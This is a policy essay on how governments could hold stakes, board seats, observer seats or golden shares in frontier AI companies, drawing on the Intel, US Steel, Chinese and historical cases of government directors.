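Directors act as a group, and a single director cannot give orders to the company's staff. On a nine-member board, five directors are normally enough to hold a meeting, and a majority of those present decides. If only five attend, three votes can approve a budget or dismiss a chief executive, so a government director who attends every meeting has somewhat more than a ninth of the influence over the board's decisions.

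A director's most valuable power is probably access to information. A shareholder who wants to inspect company records must make a sworn demand, explain its purpose and usually gets only formal documents such as board minutes. A director can examine any company records for a purpose reasonably related to the job, which could include raw safety test results. If the company refuses, it has to prove in court that the director's purpose is improper. In *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al*, the Delaware judge Fioravanti (2024) wrote that directors are generally entitled even to the confidential legal advice the company receives.

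Directors can also question the officers. The chief executive and the chair usually set the agenda, but any director can ask them to add an item, and they will look bad if they refuse to discuss a safety problem and something later goes wrong. A board may act without meeting only if every director consents in writing, so one government director who refuses to sign can force the others to meet and discuss the decision.

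Much of a board's detailed work happens in committees. Fan and Nguyen want the law to require AI startups to have a board committee on safety. A board can give a committee almost all of its powers. If a three-member safety committee had the power to stop a release, a government director on it would need to persuade only one colleague. But the board chooses who sits on its committees, so a majority that found the government director troublesome could leave that person out.

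### Which AI decisions reach the board

Besides the budget, boards normally approve the chief executive's pay, large share sales and the purchase of other companies. The board of a frontier AI company would also expect to approve computing contracts worth billions of dollars and the company's general policy on dangerous models. Latitude Media adds that a government director could have a say in the location of data centers and the contracts to power them.

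Researchers and managers below the board make most decisions about a model, such as what data to train it on, how to test it and which requests it should refuse. They usually also decide when to release it. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board in 2022, later said that its members learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

A board can require its own approval for the riskiest releases, such as those of any model that fails a specified test. Without such a rule, a government director might be able to vote on building a $50 billion data center but not on releasing the models that run in it. A director who cared about releases would do well to propose the rule early, before a particular product and its revenue were at stake.

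### Loyalty to the company

A director appointed by the government owes the company the same fiduciary duties as every other director. A director who thought a model needed more testing could vote to delay its release, because the company could lose customers and face lawsuits if the model caused a disaster. But voting for the same delay because the White House wanted to punish the company or help a rival would breach the duty of loyalty.

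In a public benefit corporation, the director can also cite the interests of people outside the company, such as patients at hospitals that hackers might attack using the company's model. This makes a vote for safety easier to defend when it would probably reduce profits. But the company's stated purpose may differ from the government's policy. If the government wanted a model released quickly for military use, a charter about humanity's long-term benefit would not help the director argue for the release.

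Federal law overrides state company law, so Congress could rewrite the duty, as the Sanders bill would for the fund's representatives. But the other directors would keep their ordinary duties and could still outvote the representatives. They might also be more guarded around a colleague with no obligation to protect the company's finances, and settle difficult questions before board meetings.

### Conflicts of interest

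Directors with a conflict of interest are often expected to recuse themselves, which means staying out of the discussion and the vote. Government directors would have many conflicts. They might have to leave when the board discussed a Pentagon contract, a lawsuit against a federal agency or the company's reply to an investigation. These are some of the matters officials would most like to vote on.

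The company may also withhold some legal advice from a government director. According to Fioravanti, it can do so if the parties agreed to this in advance, if the board openly set up a special committee without the director, or if the director and the company had become clear opponents. During a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon, the board could form a committee without the government director and hire separate lawyers for that committee.

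A board that excludes directors from a meeting has to do so openly. Northwest Airlines once held a board meeting without telling the directors chosen by KLM, a large shareholder that was threatening to sue. The board discussed a defense against shareholders who tried to gain control, and a Delaware court later ordered Northwest to hand over information about that discussion.

American Action Forum points out that the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies, so the government could not send the same expert to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Appointing different people with the same instructions might still lead the companies to behave alike, and federal enforcers have objected when one investor placed different people on the boards of rivals.

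### Can a serving official take the seat?

Federal law makes it hard for a serving official to be the government's director. A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, forbids federal employees to work on matters that affect the finances of an organization they serve as a director, and nearly everything a company's board decides affects its finances. For that reason, *Service on the Board of Directors of Non-Federal Entities* (1996), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that the statute prevented FBI employees from sitting on outside boards as part of their jobs.

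The Office of Legal Counsel recognized three ways around this. Congress can authorize the service, the official can obtain a waiver, or the organization can release the official from fiduciary duties if state law allows it. The last would be difficult at a Delaware company, which can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. Another of its opinions, *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 208 to Service by Federal Officials*, allowed officials to join the board of a business improvement district in Washington because the district did not count as an outside organization, but an AI company almost certainly would.

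Congress has authorized government directors before. *Public Law 91-3*, for example, had the president appoint three of the fifteen directors of the satellite company Comsat. Without a new law, the simplest solution is to choose someone who doesn't work for the government, such as a retired official or a professor. The statute would not ordinarily apply to that person, but officials would also have less control over the director's votes.

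### What the director may tell the government

Directors must keep the company's secrets, sometimes even from the shareholder who put them on the board. In 2023, funds controlled by the investor Carl Icahn owned about 1.4% of the gene-sequencing company Illumina and nominated three candidates for its board. Shareholders elected one of them, Andrew Teno, an employee of another Icahn company. Teno passed confidential documents to the funds, which used them in a lawsuit against other directors. The judge, Paul Fioravanti, ordered the material struck from the complaint.

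As Weinstein and colleagues explain, a director may share confidential information with a shareholder in two situations. The first is when the shareholder has a right to choose the director, by contract or through its own voting power. The second is when the director controls the shareholder or owes it a fiduciary duty, as the manager of an investment fund does. Courts accept that a person with "only one brain" can't know something as a director and not know it as a fund manager. Neither situation applied to Teno, because the Icahn funds had only nominated him and other shareholders' votes had elected him.

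A government with a special share that lets it elect a director would probably meet the condition, but one that owned 5% of the company and persuaded other shareholders to back its candidate probably would not. Even a shareholder that meets the condition may not pass the information on. Delaware courts developed these rules mostly for investors, and it is unclear how they would apply to a government with dozens of agencies. If the Treasury held the share, it might be allowed to hear about a safety problem but not to tell the Commerce Department, whose experts test AI models. The terms of the share could settle this by naming the agencies that may receive information.

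The shareholder also becomes an insider for trading purposes. A public fund that learned of a serious problem from its director could not lawfully sell shares before other investors found out. This would be inconvenient for a fund that regularly sold shares to pay for checks to citizens. The fund might have to separate its traders from the staff who talk to directors.

### A model that fails a safety test

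Suppose the government holds a special share that lets it elect one of nine directors at a publicly traded public benefit corporation. Ten days before a new model's release, that director reads in a board paper that the model failed a safety test because it could break into company networks without help. Managers plan to release it on schedule with extra filters, which they think will block most misuse.

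The director should first find out how bad the result is. The full test report may show that the model succeeded only with tools ordinary users won't have, or that nobody has tested the new filters. The director can question the head of safety and ask an outside expert to help read the records, although the company may object to an expert whose interests conflict with its own. If managers withhold the report, a court can order them to produce it, but ten days leaves little time for a lawsuit.

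The director can't tell the engineers to stop, but can ask the chair for an urgent meeting and propose that the board delay the release until the filters pass the test. If all nine directors attend, the proposal needs five votes.

Raising the failed test formally puts pressure on the other directors, because the minutes will record that they knew about it. Delaware directors can be personally liable if they consciously ignore signs of serious danger. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against the directors of an ice cream company after contaminated products killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Shareholders who sue after an AI accident can ask for the minutes and board papers, so a director who is unsure has a personal reason to vote for the delay.

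The director may discuss the failed test with the other directors, the company's lawyers and probably the officials who hold the special share. Telling a journalist would breach confidentiality. Going straight to a regulator would be risky unless the law required or protected the report, because failing a company's own test is not usually a crime. The director could instead urge the company to inform the regulator.

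If three colleagues agree with the director and the proposal fails by five votes to four, the managers may release the model. The director can still have the dissent written into the minutes and keep pressing for tighter limits on who can use it.

The government can sue as a shareholder if its stock is worth at least $2 million, claiming that the directors failed to balance profit against the public interest. It would probably lose, because Delaware law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in it and reached a result that some sensible person could approve. A board that read the test report and relied on new filters would probably meet that standard.

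A director may achieve more by resigning. Under federal securities rules, a publicly traded company must announce within four business days that a director has resigned over a disagreement about how the company operates, and must publish any letter the director sent it about the resignation. A director who resigned the day after the vote could therefore make the dispute public before the release, though the letter would still have to leave out confidential details. OpenAI would have neither obligation because its shares don't trade publicly.

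The director can make this threat only once, and carrying it out leaves the government without a director until it uses its special share to elect a new one. If the seat were an ordinary one, the remaining directors could normally fill the vacancy themselves, and the five who voted for the release could choose a replacement who agreed with them.

### Observers

McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that regulators could insist on board observers instead of directors. An observer may attend meetings and read board papers but not vote. Only the agreement with the company can entitle an observer to speak, question officers or see test results, whereas directors have a legal right to information that they can enforce in court. Companies usually keep the right to ask observers to leave when lawyers give advice, because an outsider's presence can make it harder to keep that advice from being disclosed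 in court.

Board observers ordinarily owe the company no fiduciary duty, so they could put the government's interests first. A serving official could also take this role more easily than a board seat, because § 208 covers directors, officers, trustees, partners and employees of an outside organization but does not expressly cover observers. Observers would still have to follow any confidentiality terms, but those terms could expressly let them report failed safety tests to a named agency.

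An observer with such an agreement could alert the agency to the failed test the same day. The director had a vote but was outvoted, and was less free to tell anyone. An observer may be the better choice for a government that mainly wants early warning and has another way to stop a release. But an observer could not force the board to discuss the test, or cast the fifth vote if the board were evenly divided.

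Observer seats may also be easier to lose than directors' seats. Microsoft obtained a nonvoting observer seat on OpenAI's board after Altman's return in 2023 and gave it up within a year.

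## Golden shares and stakes without a board seat

A government can own part of a company without sending a director or an observer to its board. Journalists use "government stake" for shares that officials hold as an investment, for a special share that lets a president stop a factory from closing, and for deals that include a board seat. One deal can combine these arrangements, but each affects different company decisions.

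| Type of stake | What the government gets | Which decisions it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Passive stake | Part of the profits, with little or no independent vote | Almost none |
| Golden share | A veto over listed decisions | Those on the list, and only by blocking them |
| Board seat | One vote among several, and access to company records | Those that reach the board, if enough other directors agree |

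DeHaven (2026), in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders’s Sovereign Wealth Fund*, counted more than 20 companies in which the Trump administration had taken, or announced it would take, shares, a golden share or warrants. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. The companies are in industries such as chips, minerals, steel, defense and quantum computing.

### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to take 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel. That was 9.9% of the company, counting shares that Intel might still have to issue, according to Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025). The government paid with $8.9 billion in grants it had awarded to Intel but not yet handed over, or $20.47 a share. Most of the money came from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes US chip factories.

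The government got these shares by using leverage it already had. Early that month, President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) uses court papers to describe what followed. David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, warned Intel's chief financial officer not to mistake the offer for a negotiation. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The directors found the proposed terms unattractive, according to their minutes, but approved the deal two days later.

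Intel shareholder Richard Paisner sued the company's directors and the Commerce Department over the deal on April 10, 2026 (Justia, *Paisner v. Tan et al*, 2026). He alleges that the board gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. But even by their account, Intel gave up a tenth of the company for grants it had already been awarded. A judge will hear the case on December 10.

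The shares give officials very little say in how Intel is run. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the company's official notice of the deal, the government must vote as the board recommends on nominees and proposals. It may vote freely only on proposals that would break the agreement, damage Intel's relationship with the government or stop Intel from meeting its obligations under the deal. SiliconANGLE's *Trump says US government will take 10% stake in Intel* (2025) reported that the stake comes without a board seat. If Intel's directors postponed a factory in Ohio, the government would ordinarily still have to vote to re-elect them. The deal makes Intel's management more secure, because the board can count on nearly a tenth of the votes.

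The government also gave up leverage in exchange for its shares. Under the old grant agreement, Intel had to reach project milestones before it received money, follow workforce rules and share part of any unusually high cash flow from the projects. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing of the deal shows that the Commerce Department dropped all of these conditions except workforce rules required by law. The department kept limits on expanding chipmaking in certain foreign countries, on joint research with certain foreign entities and on using the grants for dividends or share buybacks. It also paid out $5.7 billion at once, so it could no longer threaten to withhold that money. Officials probably had more influence over Intel's factories as grant-makers than they have as shareholders.

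The warrants are the part of the deal most likely to affect Intel's decisions. If Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips, within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. At the price of $56.28 on November 6, 2026, those shares would be worth about $8.7 billion more than the government paid for them, largely at the other shareholders' expense. Intel can still sell its factories, but the warrants make a sale much more expensive, and the government doesn't need a vote or a board seat to use them.

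The stake has been a good investment, although its value has swung widely. It was worth about $61 billion at Intel's record close on June 22, 2026, and about $24 billion on November 6, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026). The lower figure is still 2.75 times the value of the grants. But Intel's share price rose along with other chip stocks, so the gain is not evidence that the government improved the company.

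It is hard to name a decision that Intel has made differently because the government owns shares. The administration's support may still have been worth something to the company, and Shapiro had urged Intel to consider its value, including with customers. Nvidia bought $5 billion of Intel's stock in a deal that closed in December 2025, but the timing alone doesn't show that the government's stake was the reason.

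The stake also creates risks for Intel. The company warned investors that other governments might now ask for shares instead of giving grants, and that foreign regulators might treat it differently. Customers outside the United States provided 76% of its revenue in 2024. An AI company that sells to foreign hospitals, banks and ministries could face suspicion for the same reason.

### Could the government repeat the deal with an AI company?

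The Intel deal rests on the CHIPS Act. Intel's funding agreement was an "other transaction" under that law, a flexible type of agreement outside the usual rules for federal contracts and grants. Even so, Intel warned investors that a court or a later administration might find the deal unauthorized. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) object in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* that no law clearly authorizes agencies across the government to take such stakes.

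OpenAI and Anthropic have no unpaid chip grants comparable to Intel's that officials could convert into shares. This is one reason a deal like OpenAI's reported 5% offer would probably need an act of Congress, as Axios noted. If Congress copied the Intel terms, the public would share in OpenAI's profits but have almost no influence over its models.

In May 2026 the administration announced further stakes, worth $2 billion, in nine companies involved in quantum computing, including Rigetti, Quantinuum and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do some calculations far faster than ordinary machines, and a powerful enough one could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. The tax law professor Avi-Yonah, in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, suspects that the government wants to control this technology more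 than it wants to profit from it.

Shares alone won't give the government control, though that may be the motive for holding them. The stakes average about $220 million a company. If a quantum company planned to sell a code-breaking machine to a foreign buyer, the government could not stop the sale as a small shareholder, but it could do so with an export ban, whether or not it owned any shares.

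### The US Steel golden share

The golden share in US Steel carries no claim on profits, but it lets the president block specific decisions. The Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed to buy US Steel in 2023, and President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025 on national security grounds. Trump ordered a new review and approved the sale that June, on condition that the government receive the share.

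American Machinist's *Nippon Steel Completes US Steel Takeover* lists the decisions that need the president's consent:

- reducing the investment that Nippon Steel promised, which is $11 billion by 2028
- changing US Steel's name or moving its headquarters
- moving the company, its production or its jobs abroad
- buying competitors in the United States
- certain decisions about closing or idling American plants, and about trade, labor and foreign supplies.

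Under US Steel's charter, anything the company does without the required consent is void, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. The charter gives the veto to Trump by name, or to someone he designates, while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce Departments under any other president, PublicSource reported.

The White House soon used the share. In September 2025 US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but keep paying the roughly 800 workers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would use his veto, and US Steel reversed its decision. Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025) quotes the White House crediting the "threat" of the golden share.

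US Steel would not discuss the White House's account, saying only that it had found a way to keep supplying the plant with slabs. But the account is believable, because US Steel had been winding the plant down since 2019 and changed course within weeks of its announcement. The threat was enough because the company had little reason to doubt Trump would carry it out. Using the veto would have cost the government almost nothing, and US Steel would have had to pay for the plant whether it gave in or was vetoed.

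The golden share also comes with a board seat. On November 20, 2025, Trump (2025) gave the seat to David Shapiro, the lawyer who had pressed Intel, and put another Commerce official, William Kimmitt, in charge of the veto. Shapiro keeps the seat only while he works for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. In his letter, Trump cited no exemption from the conflict-of-interest statute that usually keeps serving officials off company boards. The veto had already saved the Granite City operation two months earlier, which a lone director could not have done if the rest of the board objected.

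Union negotiations in 2026 showed some of the limits of the veto. The president could already stop US Steel from moving jobs overseas, so the United Steelworkers had less to bargain for when contract talks began. But the company can still move jobs to non-union plants inside the United States, which was one of the union's main fears about the sale. Labor experts quoted in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) also expected US Steel to be more cautious about raising wages, because it can no longer cut other costs freely. The protection expires in 2027 for Granite City and in 2035 for the other plants.

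The government could demand the share because a foreign company was buying an American one. A federal committee known as CFIUS reviews such purchases, and the president can block any that threaten national security. Courts cannot review the president's finding that a threat exists. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, concludes that the golden share would probably survive a legal challenge. It also notes that the companies agreed to the terms, though refusing would have meant losing a sale worth more than $14 billion.

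No foreign company is trying to buy OpenAI or Anthropic, so officials can't use this route to demand a veto over everything those companies do. CFIUS can also review some foreign investments in sensitive technology that fall short of a takeover. A large investment by a Gulf state's fund might therefore let officials demand conditions, but those conditions would have to address the risk from that investment.

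### China's 1% stakes

China's government has taken stakes, usually of about 1%, in the domestic subsidiaries of large internet companies. Officials call them special management shares. A 2013 Communist Party plan proposed them for media companies, as a way to keep control over news while allowing private investment.

In 2020 a state-backed investor paid about 10.7 million yuan ($1.5 million) for 1% of the main domestic subsidiary of Weibo, a social media platform. The investor could also appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. In 2021 another state-backed investor bought 1% of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and also received one of its three board seats. An Alibaba media subsidiary sold a similar stake in early 2023.

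The effect of these stakes is hard to measure, because the same government licenses the companies, orders them to remove posts and can shut down their products. The order of events suggests that these other powers influenced the companies more than the stakes did. In 2018, three years before the state bought into ByteDance's subsidiary, regulators closed the company's popular joke-sharing app. ByteDance's founder apologized publicly and promised to increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. Alibaba paid an antitrust fine of 18.2 billion yuan in 2021, well before its subsidiary sold the stake.

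Even after the state had its share in Weibo, the internet regulator penalized the company 44 times in the first eleven months of 2021 for content on its platform, with fines totaling 14.3 million yuan. Officials would have had less need for the fines if the right to appoint a director had given them reliable control over what Weibo published. Such stakes may still give officials earlier warning of a company's plans and more regular contact with its managers. But a 1% stake would probably achieve much less in a country without China's censorship laws.

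### The argument for a veto over AI companies

Avi-Yonah thinks control is the most valuable thing a public stake in AI companies could bring. He doubts a public fund could rely on selling shares for revenue, because it would eventually run out of them. A stake would also expose politicians to blame, since voters might ask why the government had not prevented harm caused by a company it partly owned. Avi-Yonah therefore sees regulation as the main benefit of Bearer-Friend and Polcz's stock tax and criticizes them for asking only for limited voting rights. He wants the government to have a golden share in each leading AI company.

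He is right that a veto is stronger than a small block of votes. It can also cover decisions that shareholders never vote on, such as whether to release a model. Even half of the shareholder votes would not give the government direct control over a release.

Avi-Yonah's historical example is less convincing. He compares AI companies to the railroads and the power and water companies that American states and the federal government began to regulate as public utilities in the late nineteenth century. But public commissions controlled those companies mostly by setting prices and standards of service, which didn't require owning a share. The example therefore supports having a strong regulator at least as well as it supports having a golden share.

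The point about blame also counts against a golden share. If a company's model helped criminals shut down a hospital, officials who had held a veto over its release and not used it would share the responsibility, while officials whose government only owned 5% of the company could say they had no control over the release. Officials with a veto might therefore block too many releases, because voters notice a disaster more readily than a six-month delay to a useful product.

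### Five vetoes and what they would miss

The US Steel list protects factories, jobs and investment. A list for an AI company would have to cover models, and could include these vetoes:

| The company would need consent to | The veto would miss |
|---|---|
| Release a model that fails a set test for hacking or weapons-related abilities | Use of the model inside the company, and new tools that make an already released model more dangerous |
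| Start a training run above a set size | Smaller runs that produce an equally capable model with better methods |
| Sell control of the company, or a copy of its best model, to a foreign buyer | Theft of the model, and researchers who leave for a foreign rival |
| Move its main research or computing sites abroad | New sites that a foreign partner builds and owns |
| Weaken its published safety policy | Cuts to the testing budget that leave the policy's wording unchanged |

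The veto over releases would be the most useful. In the earlier example, the government's director lost the vote to delay a dangerous model. With a golden share, an official could have blocked the release without persuading anyone on the board.

The official would first have to hear about the failed test. US Steel had to tell its workers that their plant would stop processing steel, so the news would inevitably become public. But an AI company's staff can run a test, see a bad result and tell nobody outside. A release veto would therefore need a rule that the company must report certain test results, or an observer who sees them. The company could also choose an easier version of the test, so the golden share's terms would have to specify who runs it and how.

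Making an unapproved action legally void would work less well for AI than for steel. A court can treat an unapproved merger as if it never happened. But if a company releases a model for download without approval, thousands of copies may exist before a judge reads the complaint. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can cut off access, but users may already have done damage with it.

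The government also can't use a veto to directly order a company to do something, such as hire more security staff. But officials could bargain, for example by approving a release only if the company spent another month on testing. The Harvard Law Review comment describes this flexibility as an advantage of golden shares, because the company can argue its case instead of obeying a fixed rule. That suits a steelmaker that closes a plant every few years, but an AI company that releases a model every few months would constantly need permission from officials who could change their conditions each time.

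Some of those conditions might have nothing to do with safety. An official could hold up a model because it gave unflattering answers about the president, and the company might change the answers to avoid a delay. The Harvard Law Review comment found no constitutional right at stake in the US Steel vetoes, but courts might well see a veto over an AI model differently. Huddleston and DeHaven argue that a model's designers have free speech rights in how they design it. A veto limited to specified hacking and weapons tests would be easier to defend than one that covered every release.

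The veto would also bind only the companies that had issued a golden share. If OpenAI needed consent for a release and Google did not, a three-month delay would send some of OpenAI's customers to Google, perhaps to use a model with the same dangerous ability. Congress could require every frontier AI company to issue a golden share, but it could also use the same law to set testing rules. Companies would then know the rules before they trained a model, although officials would have less freedom to respond to a danger that Congress had not foreseen.

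## What happened where governments appointed directors

A golden share lets officials stop a decision themselves, while a government director has to spot a problem and then persuade the other directors to act on it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expected public owners to be good at this, because owners get information directly from the company and can act before harm occurs, while regulators mostly react afterwards. But their precedents were pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, which mainly buy shares and vote them. Cases where governments appointed directors to private companies are a better test.

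| Company | Government's seats | What the directors were for |
|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific railroad, from 1864 | 5 of 20 | Inspecting the line and reporting to the Interior Secretary |
| Comsat, from 1964 | 3 of 15 | No duties beyond those of other directors |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, until 2004 | 5 of 18 at each | Speaking for the housing industry and for borrowers |
| Bailed-out banks that missed six dividends, from 2011 | Up to 2 extra | Serving the bank and all its shareholders |

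### Union Pacific

The federal government gave Union Pacific land and lent it bonds to build the eastern part of the first railroad across the United States. In return, Congress gave the directors appointed by the U.S. president unusually strong powers in 1864. At least one of them had to sit on every committee. They had to visit the line often enough to know its condition. They also had a legal duty to tell the Interior Secretary anything his department ought to know, whereas directors of a Delaware company today must usually keep its secrets.

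Even so, the government's directors did not prevent one of the largest frauds of the century. The railroad's main shareholders also owned a construction company, Crédit Mobilier, and had the railroad pay it inflated prices to build the line. Suppose a mile of track cost $40,000 to build and the railroad paid $60,000 for it. The railroad, which had borrowed heavily from the government, lost the extra $20,000, and its main shareholders received it as Crédit Mobilier dividends. The reference publisher EBSCO puts the total overcharge at $19 million, while other estimates are more than twice as high.

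One government director, the New York congressman James Brooks, shared in the profits. He joined the board in October 1867, two months after the railroad agreed to a $47 million construction contract. According to *Credit Mobilier Investigation*, an 1873 U.S. House of Representatives committee report, he demanded 200 Crédit Mobilier shares that December and settled for 100. He paid $10,000 for them, about half their value, and received railroad stock and bonds as a bonus. He later obtained another 50 shares to which the committee thought he had no right. The law barred government directors from owning stock in the railroad but didn't mention its contractors, yet Brooks put the shares in his son-in-law's name.

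The committee found that the contract had gone ahead "without the slightest opposition from him". The House censured Brooks in February 1873, according to Infoplease's *James BROOKS, Congress, NY (1810-1873)*, and he died two months later.

Five honest directors might not have stopped the contract either, because they would have been outnumbered by fifteen colleagues elected by shareholders who profited from it. Their best option was to warn the Interior Secretary. The government could have hurt the railroad by withholding its bonds, which it handed over only after separate inspectors had certified each finished stretch of track. But checking what the railroad had paid for the track was not part of the inspectors' job.

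Congress kept the seats for more than two decades after the scandal. William Coombs, a government director, testified about the railroad in 1896 (House Committee on the Pacific Railroads, *Statement of Hon. William J. Coombs*).

The Sanders bill's ban on commissioners owning shares is broader than the railroad law's because it also covers chipmakers and data center operators. But it might not cover a construction firm that builds data centers, much as the railroad law's ban didn't cover Crédit Mobilier.

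### Comsat

Congress created Comsat in 1962 as a private company to run international communications satellites. The president appointed some of its directors, which offered some reassurance to senators who had wanted the government to own the system. Telephone and telegraph companies elected six other directors, and ordinary shareholders elected six more. The telephone companies had a conflict of interest because they also owned undersea cables that competed with satellites.

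President Johnson's first three appointees were the chairman of General Motors, the head of the country's largest union federation and the president of the University of California. All three had demanding jobs elsewhere. The law didn't require them to report to anyone, and it didn't specify how their role differed from that of the other directors.

No major Comsat decision is known to have depended on the votes of the directors the president appointed. The government could also control the company through the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated its prices and in 1975 ordered it to lower them, more than a decade after the first presidential appointees had joined the board. The seats may have given the White House useful contacts at Comsat, but that is a small benefit from appointing a fifth of the board.

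### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from banks, which gives the banks money to lend again. Before 2008 both companies belonged to private shareholders, but Congress had written their charters. The president appointed five of each company's directors for one-year terms. At least one had to come from home building, one from mortgage lending and one from real estate. Another had to have a record of working for consumers or low-income households.

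At least three of the five directors the president appointed to each of the boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac came from industries that did more business when the two companies bought more mortgages, so they were poorly placed to urge caution. Presidents also used the seats to reward allies. Bill Clinton, for example, appointed his former adviser Rahm Emanuel to Freddie Mac's board in 2000.

The presidential directors did not prevent serious accounting failures at either company. Freddie Mac admitted in 2003 that it had understated its past profits by about $5 billion, partly to make its growth look steady. Fannie Mae later cut its reported past profits by $6.3 billion. In 2006 the companies' regulator criticized Fannie Mae's whole board for failing to inform itself or to act independently of the chief executive.

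President George W. Bush stopped filling the seats in 2004. His administration worried that presidential appointees made investors think the government would pay the companies' debts. The seats were therefore empty when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought many of the risky mortgages that ruined them, so their collapse in 2008 is weaker evidence about presidential directors than the accounting scandals are. Congress abolished the seats that July. In September the government took over both companies and eventually put about $190 billion into them, the rescue investors had expected.

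### Banks that missed their dividends

Government directors have a much better record at American banks. During the 2008 financial crisis, the Treasury began investing $205 billion in 707 banks, mostly by buying preferred shares that paid quarterly dividends. If a bank missed six dividends, the Treasury could appoint up to two directors. *The Carrot and the Stick* (Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues, 2021) tested whether bank managers tried to avoid these appointments.

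The study measured the average change in the number of dividends a bank had missed from one quarter to the next. An average of 1 would mean that every bank missed its next dividend too. Banks that paid, or caught up on old dividends, lowered the average.

| Dividends already missed | Average change in the next quarter |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | +0.77 to +0.80 |
| 4 | +0.64 |
| 5 | +0.42 |
| 6 | +0.77 |

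Banks became much more likely to pay after missing five dividends, when missing a sixth would let the Treasury choose directors. After the sixth, they went back to missing payments. No other penalty began at that point, so the threat of government directors is the most likely explanation.

In 2013 the Treasury announced that it would no longer appoint directors. Banks that had missed fewer than six dividends then let their capital ratios fall, according to *The Carrot and the Stick* (Pezone, 2023), a summary by one of the researchers. A capital ratio measures how much of a bank's own money is available to absorb losses. Managers had apparently kept extra capital so that one bad quarter wouldn't force them to miss a dividend.

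The evidence on directors who joined boards is weaker. Of the 162 banks that became eligible, the Treasury sent directors to only 16, choosing mainly larger banks. Mücke and colleagues could match 12 of these with similar banks that had received government money but no directors. After the directors arrived, bad loans fell by about 3.4 percentage points as a share of total lending, compared with the matched banks. The return on assets rose by about 1.1 percentage points. Chief executives' pay fell by roughly a quarter, but they were not noticeably more likely to lose their jobs.

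Twelve banks is a small sample, and the Treasury did not choose them at random. They started with somewhat more bad loans than the matched banks, so they had more room to recover. The two groups had followed similar trends before the appointments, which makes it more plausible that the directors helped. But *The carrot and the stick*, published in an economics journal by Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues (2024), says only that the appointments "were associated with" better performance and lower pay.

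Citigroup's chief executive, Vikram Pandit, did lose his job, though its new directors joined under a different arrangement. In 2009 Citigroup asked the Treasury to exchange some of the preferred shares it held in the bank for ordinary ones, and agreed that most of its directors would be independent. One of the new directors, Michael O'Neill, later became chairman and forced Pandit out in October 2012. The number of other banks eligible for Treasury directors then began to fall, and more of them bought back the Treasury's shares.

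Mücke and colleagues think Pandit's dismissal frightened other chief executives. Banks also had a financial reason to leave, because the dividend rose from 5% to 9% after five years, in late 2013 or 2014 for most of them. But banks that had missed fewer than six dividends did not start leaving faster, although their dividends rose too.

The Treasury's directors were generally experienced and independent. Only one of the 26 had previously worked with the bank's chief executive. Of the 19 whose committee work is known, ten sat on the audit committee, which checks the accounts. Their task was also easier than an AI safety director's would be. Fewer bad loans and lower executive pay benefit shareholders, so the other directors had little reason to resist. An AI safety director who wanted to delay a profitable model would be asking the other directors to accept lower profits.

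The Treasury had less success with observers. It could ask to send one after a bank missed five dividends, but banks could refuse, and several did. A government that wants an observer on an AI company's board would need the right to appoint one.

### Workers on German boards

Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggested that Congress could reserve seats on AI companies' boards for the public, as Germany reserves some board seats for workers. German stock corporations have an executive board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the executives and approves the largest decisions. Until 1994 nearly all of these companies had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board.

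That year parliament dropped the requirement for companies incorporated on or after August 10, unless they had more than 500 employees. Older companies had to keep their worker directors. Two similar companies founded a few weeks apart could therefore have different kinds of boards for decades. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compared companies founded in the two years before the cut-off with those founded in the two years after. It found no sign that founders had waited for the new rule, which was a last-minute compromise between political parties.

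Workers' pay was almost the same in both groups. After allowing for differences between the workers, the researchers could rule out an effect larger than about 4%. Workers' share of the companies' income did not rise either. If a third of the seats had given workers much influence, their pay should have been higher.

Worker directors do not seem to have deterred investors. Companies that had them owned more buildings, equipment and other fixed assets per worker. The estimated difference is more than 50%, but the estimates are so imprecise that the true figure could be far smaller. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling had predicted in 1979 that workers with power over a company would spend its assets on themselves, and that it would struggle to raise money. The finding is weak evidence that public directors would not drive investors away from AI companies. The Sanders bill is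 a harder case because it would also take half of the shares.

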